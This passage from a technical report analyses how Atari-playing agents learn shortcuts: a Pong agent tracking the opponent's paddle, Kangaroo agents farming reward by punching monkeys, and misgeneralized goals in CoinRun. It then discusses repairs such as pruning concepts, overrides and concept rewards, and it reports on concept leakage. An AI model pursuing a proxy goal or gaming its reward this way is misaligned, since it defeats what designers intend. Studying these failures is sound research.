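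If it is correct, the comparison between the agents is unfair, because nothing would have changed for the pixel agent in at least one of the ten altered games. Derstroff and colleagues found that this agent lost only 7 percent of its performance across those games, about the same as the better agents with relative coordinates.

Differences in training length are a less convincing explanation. The 2024 agents trained for 20 million frames and the 2026 agents for 40 million, and the extra practice might teach a pixel agent to use the ball for the few points that copying the opponent loses. But the agents with absolute coordinates also trained for 40 million frames and still collapsed, so extra training alone does not remove the dependence on the opponent. Training length could explain the difference only if it helped pixel agents and not the others.

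How the software represents a missing object could also explain part of the pattern among the agents that read the object list. An object-vector agent has a fixed number of inputs, so some value must replace the missing opponent's position. If that value is zero and the agent uses absolute coordinates, the input places the opponent in the top left corner of the screen. In training, an opponent near the top meant a ball near the top, so the agent might move its paddle up and keep it there. With relative coordinates, zero could instead mean that the opponent is level with the agent's paddle, which gives the agent no reason to move. This is a guess, and it depends on the order in which the software fills in the zeros and converts the coordinates.

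The lazy enemy provides some evidence that missing values do not fully explain the agents' failures. In the May 2025 study, the opponent was always on the list, but the object-vector agent's score fell from 19 to −20. At least some agents given object lists therefore depend on the opponent even when nothing is missing from their input.

Hiding the opponent removes a cue, while the lazy enemy gives the agent a false one. An agent that combines several cues might manage without the opponent's paddle but still go wrong if the paddle is somewhere misleading. The 2024 and 2025 pixel agents each failed one test, so their results are compatible. The 2026 pixel agent only faced the hidden enemy, and testing it against the lazy enemy would show whether it uses the shortcut. The lazy enemy changes the game's memory, so the change also appears on the screen.

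The Freeway results conflict in a similar way. The 2026 pixel agent scored 32 whether the cars were moving or stopped, while the 2025 PPO agent fell from 31 to 7.6 when the cars stopped. These alterations do change what is on the screen, but the different positions of the cars may be enough to explain the difference. Derstroff and colleagues used a version in which the stopped cars form a tunnel for the chicken, and the 2025 agent also did well when the cars were out of its way.

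### Telling a shortcut from unfamiliar input

A large drop in score does not prove that an agent used a shortcut, as an experiment by Derstroff and colleagues shows. They trimmed part of the picture's empty border, which shifted everything on screen by a few pixels, and for agents with object lists they added the same shift to every coordinate. The ball, the opponent and the agent's paddle kept their relative positions, and the opponent followed the ball as before. The pixel agent's score still fell from 17 to −19, and the score of the transformer with absolute coordinates fell from 18 to −15.

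These collapses are nearly as large as those in the hidden-enemy test, although the link between opponent and ball was intact. The agents had only seen the picture in one place and failed when it moved. Someone who had tested the pixel agent only by hiding a paddle might have blamed the same kind of breakdown on a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues drew this distinction between an agent that stops doing anything sensible and one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

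Hiding the enemy is a poor test because a Pong screen without a left paddle never appears in training, and neither does a list of objects without an opponent. In a SCoBot's tree, all distances to a missing object are zero, so D(Enemy, Player).y > 8 is always false. The agent then behaves as if both paddles were level, whatever the ball is doing. The agent's collapse shows that the rule matters, but a rule that rarely used the opponent might also fail if its input were stuck at zero.

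The lazy enemy is a better test because every object is present and somewhere it could have been during training. Only the combination of positions is new, since the opponent no longer moves with the ball. An unusual combination can still make a network play worse for reasons other than the shortcut, but a tester can rule this out in several ways.

One check is to add a comparison version that changes the game about as much but keeps the cue intact. For example, HackAtari can make the Pong ball drift upwards. The opponent still follows the ball, so an agent that copies the opponent should play reasonably well, while an agent that can't handle unfamiliar movement should do badly. An agent that handles the drift but fails against the lazy enemy probably depends on the opponent.

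A tester can also look at the agent's mistakes. If the agent follows the opponent, its paddle should repeatedly end up near the lazy opponent's height. If the agent is merely confused, its paddle should end up at scattered heights. Whenever the agent misses, the tester can record the heights of both paddles and the ball, and calculate whether the agent's paddle was closer to the opponent's paddle or to the ball. This uses the same data as the score but gives much more evidence about the cause.

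HackAtari also includes a version in which the opponent moves in parallel with the agent's own paddle. If an agent relies on the distance between the paddles, that distance would stay nearly constant however the agent moved. The agent would keep making the same move, and its paddle would probably drift to the edge of the screen. A ball-following agent would not have this problem. Because the agent's decision tree is readable, a person can predict this behavior before running the game, and a specific prediction that comes true is much stronger evidence of the shortcut than a low score.

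### Why a weak agent can look robust

The share of performance that an agent keeps doesn't measure how well it played in the original game. In the May 2025 study, a player that pressed buttons at random scored −20.6 both in ordinary Pong and against the lazy enemy. By the formula above, it kept 100 percent of its performance, because it had no skill to lose. No PPO or DQN pixel agent came close to that percentage.

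The SCoBots' result in Breakout has some of the same problem. They kept their full score when the paddle and ball turned red, while the PPO pixel agent kept 1 percent. But the SCoBots scored only 21 points in the ordinary game, against 391 for the pixel agent. That is more than the 8 points scored by the inexperienced people in the study, but less than the 30.5 that researchers commonly use as the human reference. The SCoBot outscored the pixel agent 21 to 4 with the red paddle, but scored only 21 to the pixel agent's 413 with red bricks.

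A weak agent may also never reach the situations that would reveal a shortcut. An agent that loses the ball early in Breakout never faces the fast balls and nearly empty walls that come later, so an alteration that only matters at that stage cannot lower its score. The tester would see little or no drop and might conclude that the agent had learned the game properly.

It is therefore best to report both scores and include an agent that is strong in the ordinary game. The planes agent is a useful comparison. It scored 371 in ordinary Breakout and 390 with the red paddle and ball, so an agent can be both good at the game and robust.

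The SCoBots held up in Pong and Freeway, but their scores fell sharply in several other games. In Ms. Pac-Man they dropped from 3,620 points to 90 when the maze changed, which is less than the 202 to 232 points that random play earned in two of the new mazes. Their list of objects does not include the maze, so they may have memorised a route. In Fishing Derby they fell from 23 to −4 when the fish swapped sides, and in Bowling from 51 to 0 when only two pins were left standing.

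## Telling a wrong cue from a wrong goal and a wrong reward

If a Pong agent depends on its opponent's paddle, whoever repairs it needs to know whether the fault is a wrong cue, a wrong goal or a wrong reward, because a repair that fixes one can be useless for another.

- **Wrong cue:** the agent seeks the right outcome but relies on misleading information to reach it.
- **Wrong goal:** the agent seeks another outcome, which coincided with the right one in training.
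- **Wrong reward:** the agent seeks what its training paid for, but the designers paid for the wrong thing.

Here, an agent "seeks" the outcome that best predicts its behaviour. The agent may be a small network or a decision tree with nothing like a desire.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) shows why the diagnosis matters with the example of an agent that plans using a model of how the world works and a model of which outcomes are good. A better model of the world normally makes the agent more competent, but if its model of good outcomes is biased, the improvement helps it pursue the wrong outcome more effectively. Similarly, in Pong, a clearer view of the ball should help an agent that uses the opponent's paddle as a poor substitute for the ball, but not one that only seeks to stay level with the opponent.

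### Ruling the reward in or out

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues compare three objectives: the one the designers intend, the one they build into the training reward, and the one that best describes the agent's behaviour. If the reward differs from the intended objective, the reward is wrong. If the reward is right but the behaviour differs from it, the agent has learned the wrong goal.

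The score helps to tell a wrong reward from a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a faulty reward behaves in an unintended way but still scores highly on that reward, while an agent with the wrong goal scores poorly once conditions change. Pong gives a point for getting the ball past the opponent, which is what the designers want. Most agents earn fewer points when the opponent stops following the ball, so the reward is not the problem.

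In Kangaroo, by contrast, the problem is the reward. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor, where monkeys hold her joey captive. Delfosse and colleagues report that punching monkeys gives more total reward than climbing to the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Training such an agent on more varied levels would not help, because it is already doing what the game rewards most. Removing the monkeys from its concepts would only stop it from seeing the danger.

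However, the reward can't explain all of the unguided SCoBots' behaviour. In the ordinary game they scored lower than the guided SCoBots, which received an extra reward for approaching the joey, so they were missing points that were available to them. The pixel agents are better evidence of a faulty reward. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (May 2025) write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that Kangaroo agents put killing enemies before rescuing the joey. Their six pixel agents scored between 6,244 and 14,269 points.

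The same agents scored at most 81 points without the monkeys and coconuts, presumably because, like the agents in the HackAtari paper, they had never learned to climb. A wrong reward and a missing skill can therefore occur in the same game, and correcting the reward fixes only the first.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward easier to test. It rewrites more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. Agents trained in the new Kangaroo found the same shortcut as in the original, so a quirk of the old software is unlikely to be the cause. The tool can also deduct points for punching. If agents trained under that rule climbed to the joey, this would be good evidence that the original reward had kept them on the bottom floor.

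### Two descriptions of the Pong agent

Researchers from the same group describe the Pong fault in two ways. In one, the agent has the right goal but a bad cue. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) write in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that agents rely on the opponent's height "to situate the ball position and effectively return it", and Blüml and colleagues also say that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is.

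The SCoBot paper calls the fault "goal misalignment", its term for pursuing a proxy goal. Its appendix compares Pong with CoinRun. By this description, the agent's goal is to stay level with the opponent. But the paper attributes the fault to the flickering ball, which explains the agent's choice of cue rather than its choice of goal.

Neuwirth and Riley's experiments favour the wrong-cue description. In 10,000 rounds of training, their basic agent never scored above 15 points against an opponent that followed the ball only part of the time, far less than against one that always followed it. Neuwirth and Riley guessed that a more visible ball could replace a paddle that tracks it, so they tried a larger ball, which produced their best agent. If a clearer ball can replace the paddle, the agent was probably using the paddle as information about the ball. However, the two opponents may also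 have differed in difficulty, and Neuwirth and Riley do not state clearly which one the large-ball agent trained against.

The way agents win points also counts against the idea that their only goal is to stay level with the opponent. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the opponent easily returns flat shots, so the agent has to hit the ball with the outer 3 pixels of its paddle to send it off steeply. An agent that only tried to stay level would have no reason to do this, but the unguided SCoBots usually win easily.

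The best argument for the wrong-goal description is that the SCoBots' input concepts include the ball's exact height, so it is odd to say that they estimate this height from the opponent's paddle. The rule in the printed tree also compares the two paddles directly, without using the ball. A defender of the wrong-cue description could reply that training strengthens reliance on any input that has led to points, whether it is the ball's height or the paddle height that tracks it, and that the two inputs led to points almost equally often.

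COMET, a program by Dillies and colleagues that is designed to find causes, made a similar mistake. It works out a game's rules by searching for equations that link values in the game's memory. It correctly identified the memory cells for the ball's speed, but it also produced an equation in which the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed. The game actually moves the paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, but COMET's simpler equation fits nearly every step of a normal game. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed during play to see whether the equation still holds.

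### Pong under the strict definitions

Most Pong agents meet the first condition of Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, since they score poorly in the new setting. Nobody has checked the second condition, that the agent looks more like a goal-seeker than a device with fixed reactions. The outcome of that check would depend on how plausible one considers each reaction beforehand. "Move towards the opponent's height" is very simple, so the agent might count as a device.

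Armstrong and colleagues require a specific alternative reward that the agent maximizes in both the old and the new conditions. For Pong, this could be

R′ = −|height of own paddle − height of opponent's paddle|

An agent with this goal should keep R′ close to zero against the lazy enemy, no matter how many points it loses. The published results contain only game scores, and R′ can't be determined from those.

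Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the agent is still capable of the intended task in the new conditions, meaning that it could learn to do the task well with little extra training compared with learning from scratch. A researcher could test this by continuing to train an ordinary Pong agent against the lazy enemy and counting the frames it needs to recover. If it needs about as many as a new agent, it has lost the ability, and the failure is not goal misgeneralization.

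A wrong goal is easier to tell from a loss of skill in CoinRun, where the agent still jumps over obstacles after the coin has moved. Pong takes little skill beyond putting the paddle in the right place, so an agent with either problem misses the ball.

As with Pong, the failure in Shah and colleagues' own example could be put down to a wrong goal or a wrong cue. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, a partner often showed it the correct order, and the agent learned to follow. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than random play. They call the agent's learned goal "imitate demonstration", but its goal could equally be described as visiting the spheres in the right order, with the partner as a cue. Their definition covers both descriptions because it depends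 only on which task the behaviour fits. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a loss of skill.

By this standard, the Pong agent's failure would count as goal misgeneralization if the agent could still return the ball and its paddle accurately followed a misleading opponent, whatever its "real" goal. The distinction between a wrong cue and a wrong goal still matters for repair, because giving the agent better information about the ball should work only if the cue is the problem.

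### Steering the opponent with the ball in view

The altered games do not show whether the agent learned a wrong cue or a wrong goal. Hiding the opponent removes both the supposed cue and the supposed goal, so either explanation predicts that performance will collapse. With the lazy enemy, both predict that the agent's paddle will wait near the opponent's resting place.

A better test would steer the opponent's paddle independently of the ball and record the agent's movements:

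1. Train an agent on ordinary Pong and stop its learning.
2. Whenever the ball flies towards the agent, move the opponent's paddle smoothly to a random height. Keep the ball visible and leave its path unchanged.
3. When the ball flies back, let the opponent follow it as usual, so that rallies continue.
4. Each time the ball reaches the agent's side, record the heights of the agent's paddle (p), the ball (b) and the opponent's paddle (e).
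5. Fit the equation p = c + w_b·b + w_e·e to the records, where c is a constant.

The weights w_b and w_e measure how strongly the agent's paddle follows the ball and the opponent. Suppose the ball arrives at a height of 150 pixels while the opponent is at 70, and c is zero. An agent with w_b = 1 and w_e = 0 moves to 150 and returns the ball, while an agent with the opposite weights moves to 70. If both weights are 0.5, the agent waits at 110 and matches neither object. Two weights near zero would suggest that the agent is confused, since its paddle barely follows either object.

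Weights estimated from ordinary games are unreliable because the ball and the opponent have a correlation of 0.996. This makes the variance of each estimated weight about 125 times what it would be if the two moved independently (1/(1 − 0.996²)), so the typical error is about 11 times larger.

The test resembles one that Langosco and colleagues ran in a maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned the colour and not the shape.

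If the Pong agent follows the ball, it has neither fault. If it follows the opponent, further observations could help tell the two faults apart.

| Observation | Opponent as a cue for the ball | Goal of staying level with the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| ball approaches, opponent is elsewhere | paddle goes to the opponent's height | paddle goes to the opponent's height |
| ball flies away from the agent | paddle may stop following | paddle keeps following |
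| ball is close and clearly at another height | paddle may turn towards the ball | paddle stays with the opponent |
| critic's estimate as the ball passes a paddle that is level with the opponent | falls | stays high |

An agent that stops following the opponent when the ball flies away probably does not have the side-goal, but one that keeps following might just be waiting where it expects the ball to return. The critic's estimates are more direct evidence of which outcomes the agent treats as good, though the critic may have learned a different proxy from the policy, as it did in CoinRun.

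Existing software can run the test. The Pong modifications listed in the 2024 HackAtari paper by Delfosse and colleagues include the lazy enemy and drifting balls but no freely steered opponent, which a researcher could add by overwriting the memory cell that controls the opponent's paddle. JAXtari already has a Pong version with random opponent movements and lets other programs move objects between steps. Agents trained on the original games do not transfer directly to JAXtari, so a tester would have to train new ones. Training for 100 million steps on one graphics processor takes less than 17 minutes with object lists or less than an hour with images.

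### What a readable policy leaves to inference

The SCoBot's tree shows that the distance between the paddles can decide a move, but it does not show the goal of the move. An agent that uses the opponent to find the ball could have exactly the same tree as one that tries to stay level with the opponent.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Blüml and colleagues recommend for cases like Kangaroo, tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues note that its main difficulty is that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour in every situation observed. In ordinary Pong, "be where the ball is" and "be where the opponent is" lead to nearly the same behaviour. The tree shows the situations in which they would lead to different behaviour, and a person then has to create those situations and watch what the agent does.

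The table applies these distinctions to four games. Skiing fits none of the three kinds of fault, because its reward is reasonable but comes too late. The agent is rewarded for passing between the flags only at the end of the run, when it can no longer learn which moves led to the reward.

| Game | Kind of fault | Evidence | Repair that could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | wrong goal | agent still avoids obstacles but runs past the coin to the end of the level | vary the coin's position in training |
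| Pong | wrong cue or wrong goal, not yet settled | a rule compares the two paddles; most agents collapse when the opponent stops following the ball | remove the opponent from the concepts, or train against opponents that do not follow the ball |
| Kangaroo | wrong reward, plus a failure to learn climbing | agents score highly by punching monkeys and do not reach the joey | reward progress towards the joey |
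| Skiing | reward comes too late | unguided agents do worse than random play in the ordinary game | add rewards during the run |

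## Repair by removing concepts

If a SCoBot playing Pong relies on its opponent's paddle, a person can remove the paddle from its list of concepts and train the agent again, which Delfosse and colleagues call pruning. The new agent has to find a way to win without that cue.

### Four kinds of pruning

A person can prune at several points between the screen and the action. With a bar over everything that a person has shortened, the policy becomes

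s → Ω → Ω̄ → Γ̄ → a, with a chosen from Ā

Ω̄ is the shortened list of objects and their properties, Γ̄ the shortened list of relational concepts, and Ā the shortened list of actions. A person can shorten the list of relational concepts either by removing a function completely or by only preventing it from being applied to certain objects.

| What a person removes | Example in Pong | Consequence |
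|---|---|---|
| an object or a property | the opponent, the scores on the screen, or the colour values | every concept calculated from it disappears too |
| a relation function | the name of an object's colour | no object has this concept any more |
| a function for certain objects | the vertical distance between the two paddles | the function still works for the ball and the agent's paddle |
| an action | moving while pressing fire | the agent can no longer choose it |

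For the guided Pong agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent as an object, along with colours, orientations and five relation functions. This left 16 of the 30 concepts counted earlier, all about the ball and the agent's own paddle.

A person can easily make a mistake when choosing which actions to remove. The text of the SCoBot paper recommends dropping "fire", "left" and "right" in Pong, saying they do nothing, but "left" and "right" move the paddle in this version of the game. The only actions on the paper's list of pruned concepts and actions are the two that combine moving and firing, so the researchers probably trained the agent correctly.

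### The repaired Pong agent

Over three training runs, the guided agent averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong and the unguided one 17.2. Both scores have a spread of almost 2 points, so the two agents play equally well. The guided agent took 5 hours and 42 minutes to train, compared with 7 hours and 41 minutes for the unguided one. When the opponent was hidden, the guided agent could still play, but the unguided one could not.

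The hidden-enemy result is less impressive than it sounds, because the guided agent never receives the opponent's position. Hiding the opponent doesn't change the agent's input, so its score could hardly have dropped unless the researchers had made a mistake in the pruning. The score in ordinary Pong is more informative, because it shows that an agent can beat its opponent without seeing it. The lazy enemy is also a more demanding test, since it can change the shots that come back. The SCoBots that scored 17 against it in 2025 were probably guided.

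Pruning alone may not have produced the 17.5 points. In the main text, the researchers write that they "simply" removed the opponent, but in an appendix they write that they used extra rewards to correct their agents' goals, and they describe such a reward for Pong.

Other work supports the view that the ball and the agent's own paddle are enough for Pong. Bastani and colleagues' decision tree won every point using only these two objects, but it was trained to imitate a network whose input included the opponent. Ye and colleagues used concepts from that work and trained a network on their true values from the start. This network also scored 21 points, the maximum, and its input never included the opponent.

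The agent can play Pong without knowing where the opponent's paddle is because it doesn't have to aim at a gap. A steep shot usually gets past the built-in opponent, which catches only about 22 percent of them in Delfosse and colleagues' experiments. Knowing the paddle's position would probably help against a person, who might wait in the right place.

### Knowing which cue to remove

Pruning only works if someone knows which concept is misleading. In Pong, the readable rule about the two paddles raised the suspicion, and examining how the opponent moves confirmed it.

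Fishing Derby, where the SCoBots failed once the fish swapped sides, is harder to repair. The agents presumably learned something that depended on where the fish normally swim, but they need the positions of the fish to catch them, so there may be no concept to remove. A person would have to change the training games instead, for example by having the fish sometimes swap sides.

CoinRun is an even clearer case because an agent that has learned to run right needs no information about the wall or the coin. Its decision tree could have a leaf that outputs "go right" for almost every situation, and removing concepts would not change this.

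### What the agent still needs

The remaining concepts also have to be sufficient for the game. In Boxing, the guided SCoBots scored 69.0 against 97.1 for the unguided ones, probably because they lacked previous positions and velocities. Without them, the agent can't tell which way its opponent is moving, because SCoBots don't receive several frames at once as pixel agents do.

Removing the opponent does not work in every game. In Tennis, the agent needs to know where the opponent is so that it can hit the ball elsewhere. But the opponent also runs towards the ball, so the agent could use the opponent's position as a substitute for the ball's, as in Pong. Removing the opponent would prevent this shortcut, but the agent could no longer aim away from the opponent.

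In Tennis, Delfosse and colleagues kept the opponent but removed several relation functions and the four actions that combine a diagonal move with a shot. The guided agents scored 0.0 every time, while the unguided agents averaged 2.4. The unguided scores varied so much that this difference may not be a real loss. But the constant zero suggests that the guided agents had learned to avoid finishing points, which would be a new fault.

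A more precise repair for Tennis would be a new function that gives the opponent's position only when the agent is about to hit the ball. At that moment the agent needs the position for aiming and can already see the ball nearby. At all other times the function would return a fixed value, so the agent could not use the opponent to find the ball. SCoBots let users add such a function, but a person would still have to test whether the agent uses it as intended.

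### Cues that come back

Removing a concept achieves little if the agent can calculate it from the remaining concepts. The table shows what is left of the 30 Pong concepts after different kinds of pruning.

| What a person removes | Concepts left | Of these, about the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 30 | 14 |
| vertical distance between the paddles, in both directions | 28 | 12 |
| all distances to and from the opponent | 22 | 6 |
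| the opponent's positions and velocity, but no distances | 24 | 8 |
| the opponent as an object | 16 | 0 |

If a person removes only the vertical distance between the paddles, because this concept appeared in the suspicious rule, a network can still calculate it from the paddles' positions. With the agent's paddle at 110 and the opponent's at 98, the distance is 110 − 98 = 12 pixels. If the person instead removes the opponent's positions but leaves the distances, the network can recover the opponent's position as 110 − 12 = 98. A decision tree could approximate these subtractions with a series of thresholds, which would make the shortcut harder to spot in the rules.

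Delfosse and colleagues write that removing the opponent from the distance function forces the agent to rely on relevant concepts such as the ball's position. Their own experiment contradicts this, since neural networks usually played just as well without relations as with them. Their actual repair removed the opponent entirely, which is the only change in the table that prevents the agent from recovering the removed information.

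To find concepts that could substitute for a removed one, a person can train a small model to predict the removed concept from the remaining ones. In Pong this would raise a false alarm, because the ball's height predicts the opponent's height almost perfectly and the agent needs the ball's height to play. The check is only useful if the model's inputs exclude the concepts the agent is supposed to use.

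### Why training data can't settle the choice

Choosing which concepts to remove is hard to automate. Raman and colleagues' method offers little basis for preferring the ball to the opponent, and any method that learns only from ordinary games has the same problem. This argument is the report author's own and does not come from the papers discussed here.

Suppose an algorithm scores concepts by how well they predict the best action in recorded games. If the ball's height and the opponent's height lead to different actions in a share δ of the frames, and a wrong action costs at most L, then

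difference between the two average scores ≤ δ × L

With δ = 0.02 and L = 1, the two scores are at most 0.02 apart. The algorithm may pick either concept, depending on which frames are in the sample. Recording additional ordinary games gives a more accurate estimate of the difference but doesn't make the difference bigger.

With enough data, an algorithm would choose the ball as a cue, because the opponent lags behind it and is slightly less useful. But the algorithm could still use the opponent too, since ordinary games don't penalize an extra cue that happens to be right. Using the opponent does harm only when the opponent stops following the ball, which never happens in ordinary games when the agent has to return a shot.

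Raman and colleagues' criterion can even favor keeping the opponent, because it selects concepts that separate states with different expected returns, whether or not those states call for different actions. Suppose the agent has just hit a steep shot. If the ball is far from the opponent's paddle, the agent is about to win a point, and if the two are level, it probably isn't. The gap between the ball and the opponent separates these states very well, although the agent can no longer influence the shot. The researchers' list of possible Pong concepts includes this gap, and with room for 57 concepts, the algorithm could easily keep both the ball and the opponent.

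An algorithm could make the right choice if its recordings included games against the lazy enemy, because δ would then be large. But someone would have to suspect that the opponent is a shortcut before making it lazy, just as they would before removing it by hand. The simplest way to combine the two methods is for a person to rule out suspicious objects first and let the algorithm choose from the rest.

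### Leakage

Pruning a SCoBot works cleanly because each concept's value contains only what a fixed formula computes. Concepts that a neural network estimates from an image can leak, meaning that the value of a remaining concept may still contain information about one that a person has removed.

For example, a network might report the ball's height as 120.0 when the opponent is near the top of the screen and as 120.4 when it is near the bottom. Both values are accurate enough for a person to accept, but the network that chooses the action could learn to read the opponent's position from the decimals. A person who had removed the opponent from the list of concepts would not notice that the agent was still using its position.

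*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes an image classifier that had to recognise men and used the concept "young" to pass on the name of a basketball team, which helped it give the right answer. Leakage like this is hard to detect because it doesn't make the model's answers worse.

Reinforcement learning can encourage leakage if the reward affects the concept network. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trains agents on a combined loss, L_RL + λL_C, where L_RL measures how well the agent performs its task and L_C measures how far the concepts are from their true values. If λ is small, encoding extra useful information in a concept lowers L_RL by more than the resulting slight inaccuracy raises λL_C.

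Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training method is at fault. It rewards a value for containing its concept but never punishes it for containing more, so in the worst case a single value could encode the entire image. Their remedy adds a penalty for each concept, proportional to

(z − g(c))²

where z is the value that the network passes on, c is the true concept, and g(c) is a fixed target, which for a yes-or-no concept is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to z. A network that wanted to signal something extra by using 3.4 instead of 3.0 would pay a penalty, and the noise would usually drown out the signal anyway.

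To measure leakage, they left some picture features out of the concepts and calculated how much the concept values still revealed about those features, beyond what the true concepts reveal. Leakage is given as a percentage, where 0 means the values reveal nothing extra. The table compares ordinary bottleneck models with models under the strictest penalty.

| Pictures | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strictest penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strictest penalty |
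|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, computer-generated shapes | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| MPI3D, objects on a robot arm | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB, birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2, animals | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The Shapes3D models had to identify an object's shape, but none of their concepts described it. The ordinary model still got every shape right, so information about shape must have leaked through concepts labeled as something else. Under the strictest penalty, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Almudévar and colleagues consider this a good sign, because a model that can't use hidden information should fail when its concepts are insufficient for the task.

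The remedy worked much less well on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where the strictest penalty barely reduced the leakage. The measure can also miss leakage, because it covers only the features that the researchers chose to check. Under the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell to 2.5 percent but accuracy stayed at 100 percent, so information about the shape was still getting through.

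Some leakage happened even when it didn't improve performance. On Shapes3D, the concept values of ordinary models also revealed information about the object's orientation, which is irrelevant to its shape. Freezing the concept network, as Ye and colleagues do, therefore doesn't completely solve the problem, because the frozen network's values might still contain the opponent's position and the agent could learn to use it.

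A leakage score near zero isn't always reassuring either, because a model's concepts can carry no hidden information and still not explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated two leakage scores for four types of model, and the lowest by far belonged to a type that predicts its answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that leakage is often necessary because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A bird classifier with only 22 concepts got the species right 47.6 percent of the time, and adding 500 unlabelled values raised this to 73.3 percent. Correcting the larger model's concepts by hand also worked well, provided that its training had included such corrections.

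This defence does not apply to pruning, where the concept list is deliberately incomplete. The person may have removed exactly the information that would help the agent most in training, so any channel for extra information could bring the shortcut back. The paper accepts that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn, though it considers shortcuts a general problem of neural networks.

### Overriding concepts during play

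A person can also change a concept's value while the agent is playing, without modifying the agent itself. This test-time override needs no retraining, and the person can undo it at any moment, whereas pruning produces a new agent whose rules someone has to read again.

Most studies use overrides to correct concepts that a network has estimated wrongly. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), teams of robots played tag, with one team defending a goal. The robots had trained in simulation, and their estimates of concepts, such as which opponent to chase, were less accurate in the real world. Replacing wrong values with the right ones reduced these errors. Some agents had a residual layer, which passes on information outside the concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues suspect that overrides work less well the larger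 this layer is, because a person can't correct the information in it.

Ye and colleagues tested overrides by corrupting the concept values. In three of their environments, they changed each value at random with a probability of 20 percent, and in the pole-balancing task they added random noise. The agents' rewards dropped sharply, then rose as the researchers restored more of the true values. In a grid world with a locked door, correcting only the concept for whether the door was open changed the agent's action.

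How much overrides help also depends on which concepts an agent has. Raman and colleagues weakened their agents by cutting training short, then corrected a random half of the concepts. Agents that used concepts selected by the researchers' algorithm did best in all four environments. They beat the best alternative by 87 percent in the grid world, but by only 4 percent in Pong and 0.5 percent in Boxing. In the pole-balancing task, correcting half of the concepts raised the reward by 7 percent, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30 percent.

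Other studies use false values to test which concepts matter. In a StarCraft battle that the agents normally always won, *Escaping Local Views* (2026) forced single learned concepts on or off. Forcing one concept off cut the win rate to 0, and forcing the same concept on cut it to 30 percent, though each figure comes from only ten games. *Prism* (2026) assigned each position in the game of Go to one concept, then replaced that concept with others. The agent chose a different move in 69.4 percent of 2,500 cases. Making the agent play randomly whenever one concept was active lowered its win rate from 100 to 51.8 percent, but doing the same for 60 of the other concepts lowered it by less than 5 points each.

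Overrides can also make a model perform worse. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) attributes this to training, which normally doesn't optimize a model to perform well after someone changes its concepts. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts in ordinary bottleneck models could increase the number of errors. They attribute this to leakage, because overwriting a concept's value also erases the information hidden in it.

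Correcting the agent's value for the opponent's position can't fix the Pong shortcut, because that value is already correct. A person would have to replace it with a useful false one. Setting it to zero would repeat the hidden-enemy test, in which the agent's performance collapsed, so the ball's height is a better choice. If the lazy enemy is standing at 98 while the ball arrives at 150, the override sets the opponent's position to 150, and the agent moves to the right place while still relying on the opponent's position.

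This override should let an unguided SCoBot cope with the lazy enemy without retraining. In a readable tree, it means replacing "Enemy" with "Ball" in the rules that compare paddle heights. But the person has to know both the wrong cue and the correct one, and the program has to supply the false value in every frame. If the override stops, the agent returns to its original behavior. Overrides are therefore better suited to confirming that a concept matters before someone prunes it.

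## Repair by rewarding concepts

Pruning changes what an agent can use, but not what its training pays for, so it can't repair a faulty reward like the one in Kangaroo. A person can instead add a concept reward, an extra reward that a program calculates from the agent's own concepts at every step. Delfosse and colleagues write it as a weighted sum:

R_extra = Σ α_g × g, summed over the concepts g

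The agent trains on the game's reward plus R_extra. The person sets the weights α_g. A positive weight rewards high values of a concept, and a negative weight penalizes them. Suppose the only weighted concept is the gap between the ball and the agent's paddle, with a weight of −0.01. The agent loses 0.25 in a step when the gap is 25 pixels, but only 0.10 when the gap is 10 pixels.

The concept has to measure what the person wants to reward. A SCoBot's distances along one axis are signed, so a negative weight on the vertical distance from paddle to ball would reward the agent for staying below the ball. Rewarding nearness requires the absolute value of the distance.

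Delfosse and colleagues print three formulas that reward distance where their descriptions call for closeness. The error is probably in the write-up, since the trained agents did not behave as if they had been rewarded for staying away.

| Game | Printed formula | What the text describes |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | vertical distance from paddle to ball | the smaller the gap, the higher the reward |
| Skiing, appendix | sum of the horizontal distances to the two flags | reward for being between the flags |
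| Skiing, main text | current distance to each flag minus the previous distance, plus speed | reward for getting closer to the flags, plus speed |

### Pong: staying level with the ball

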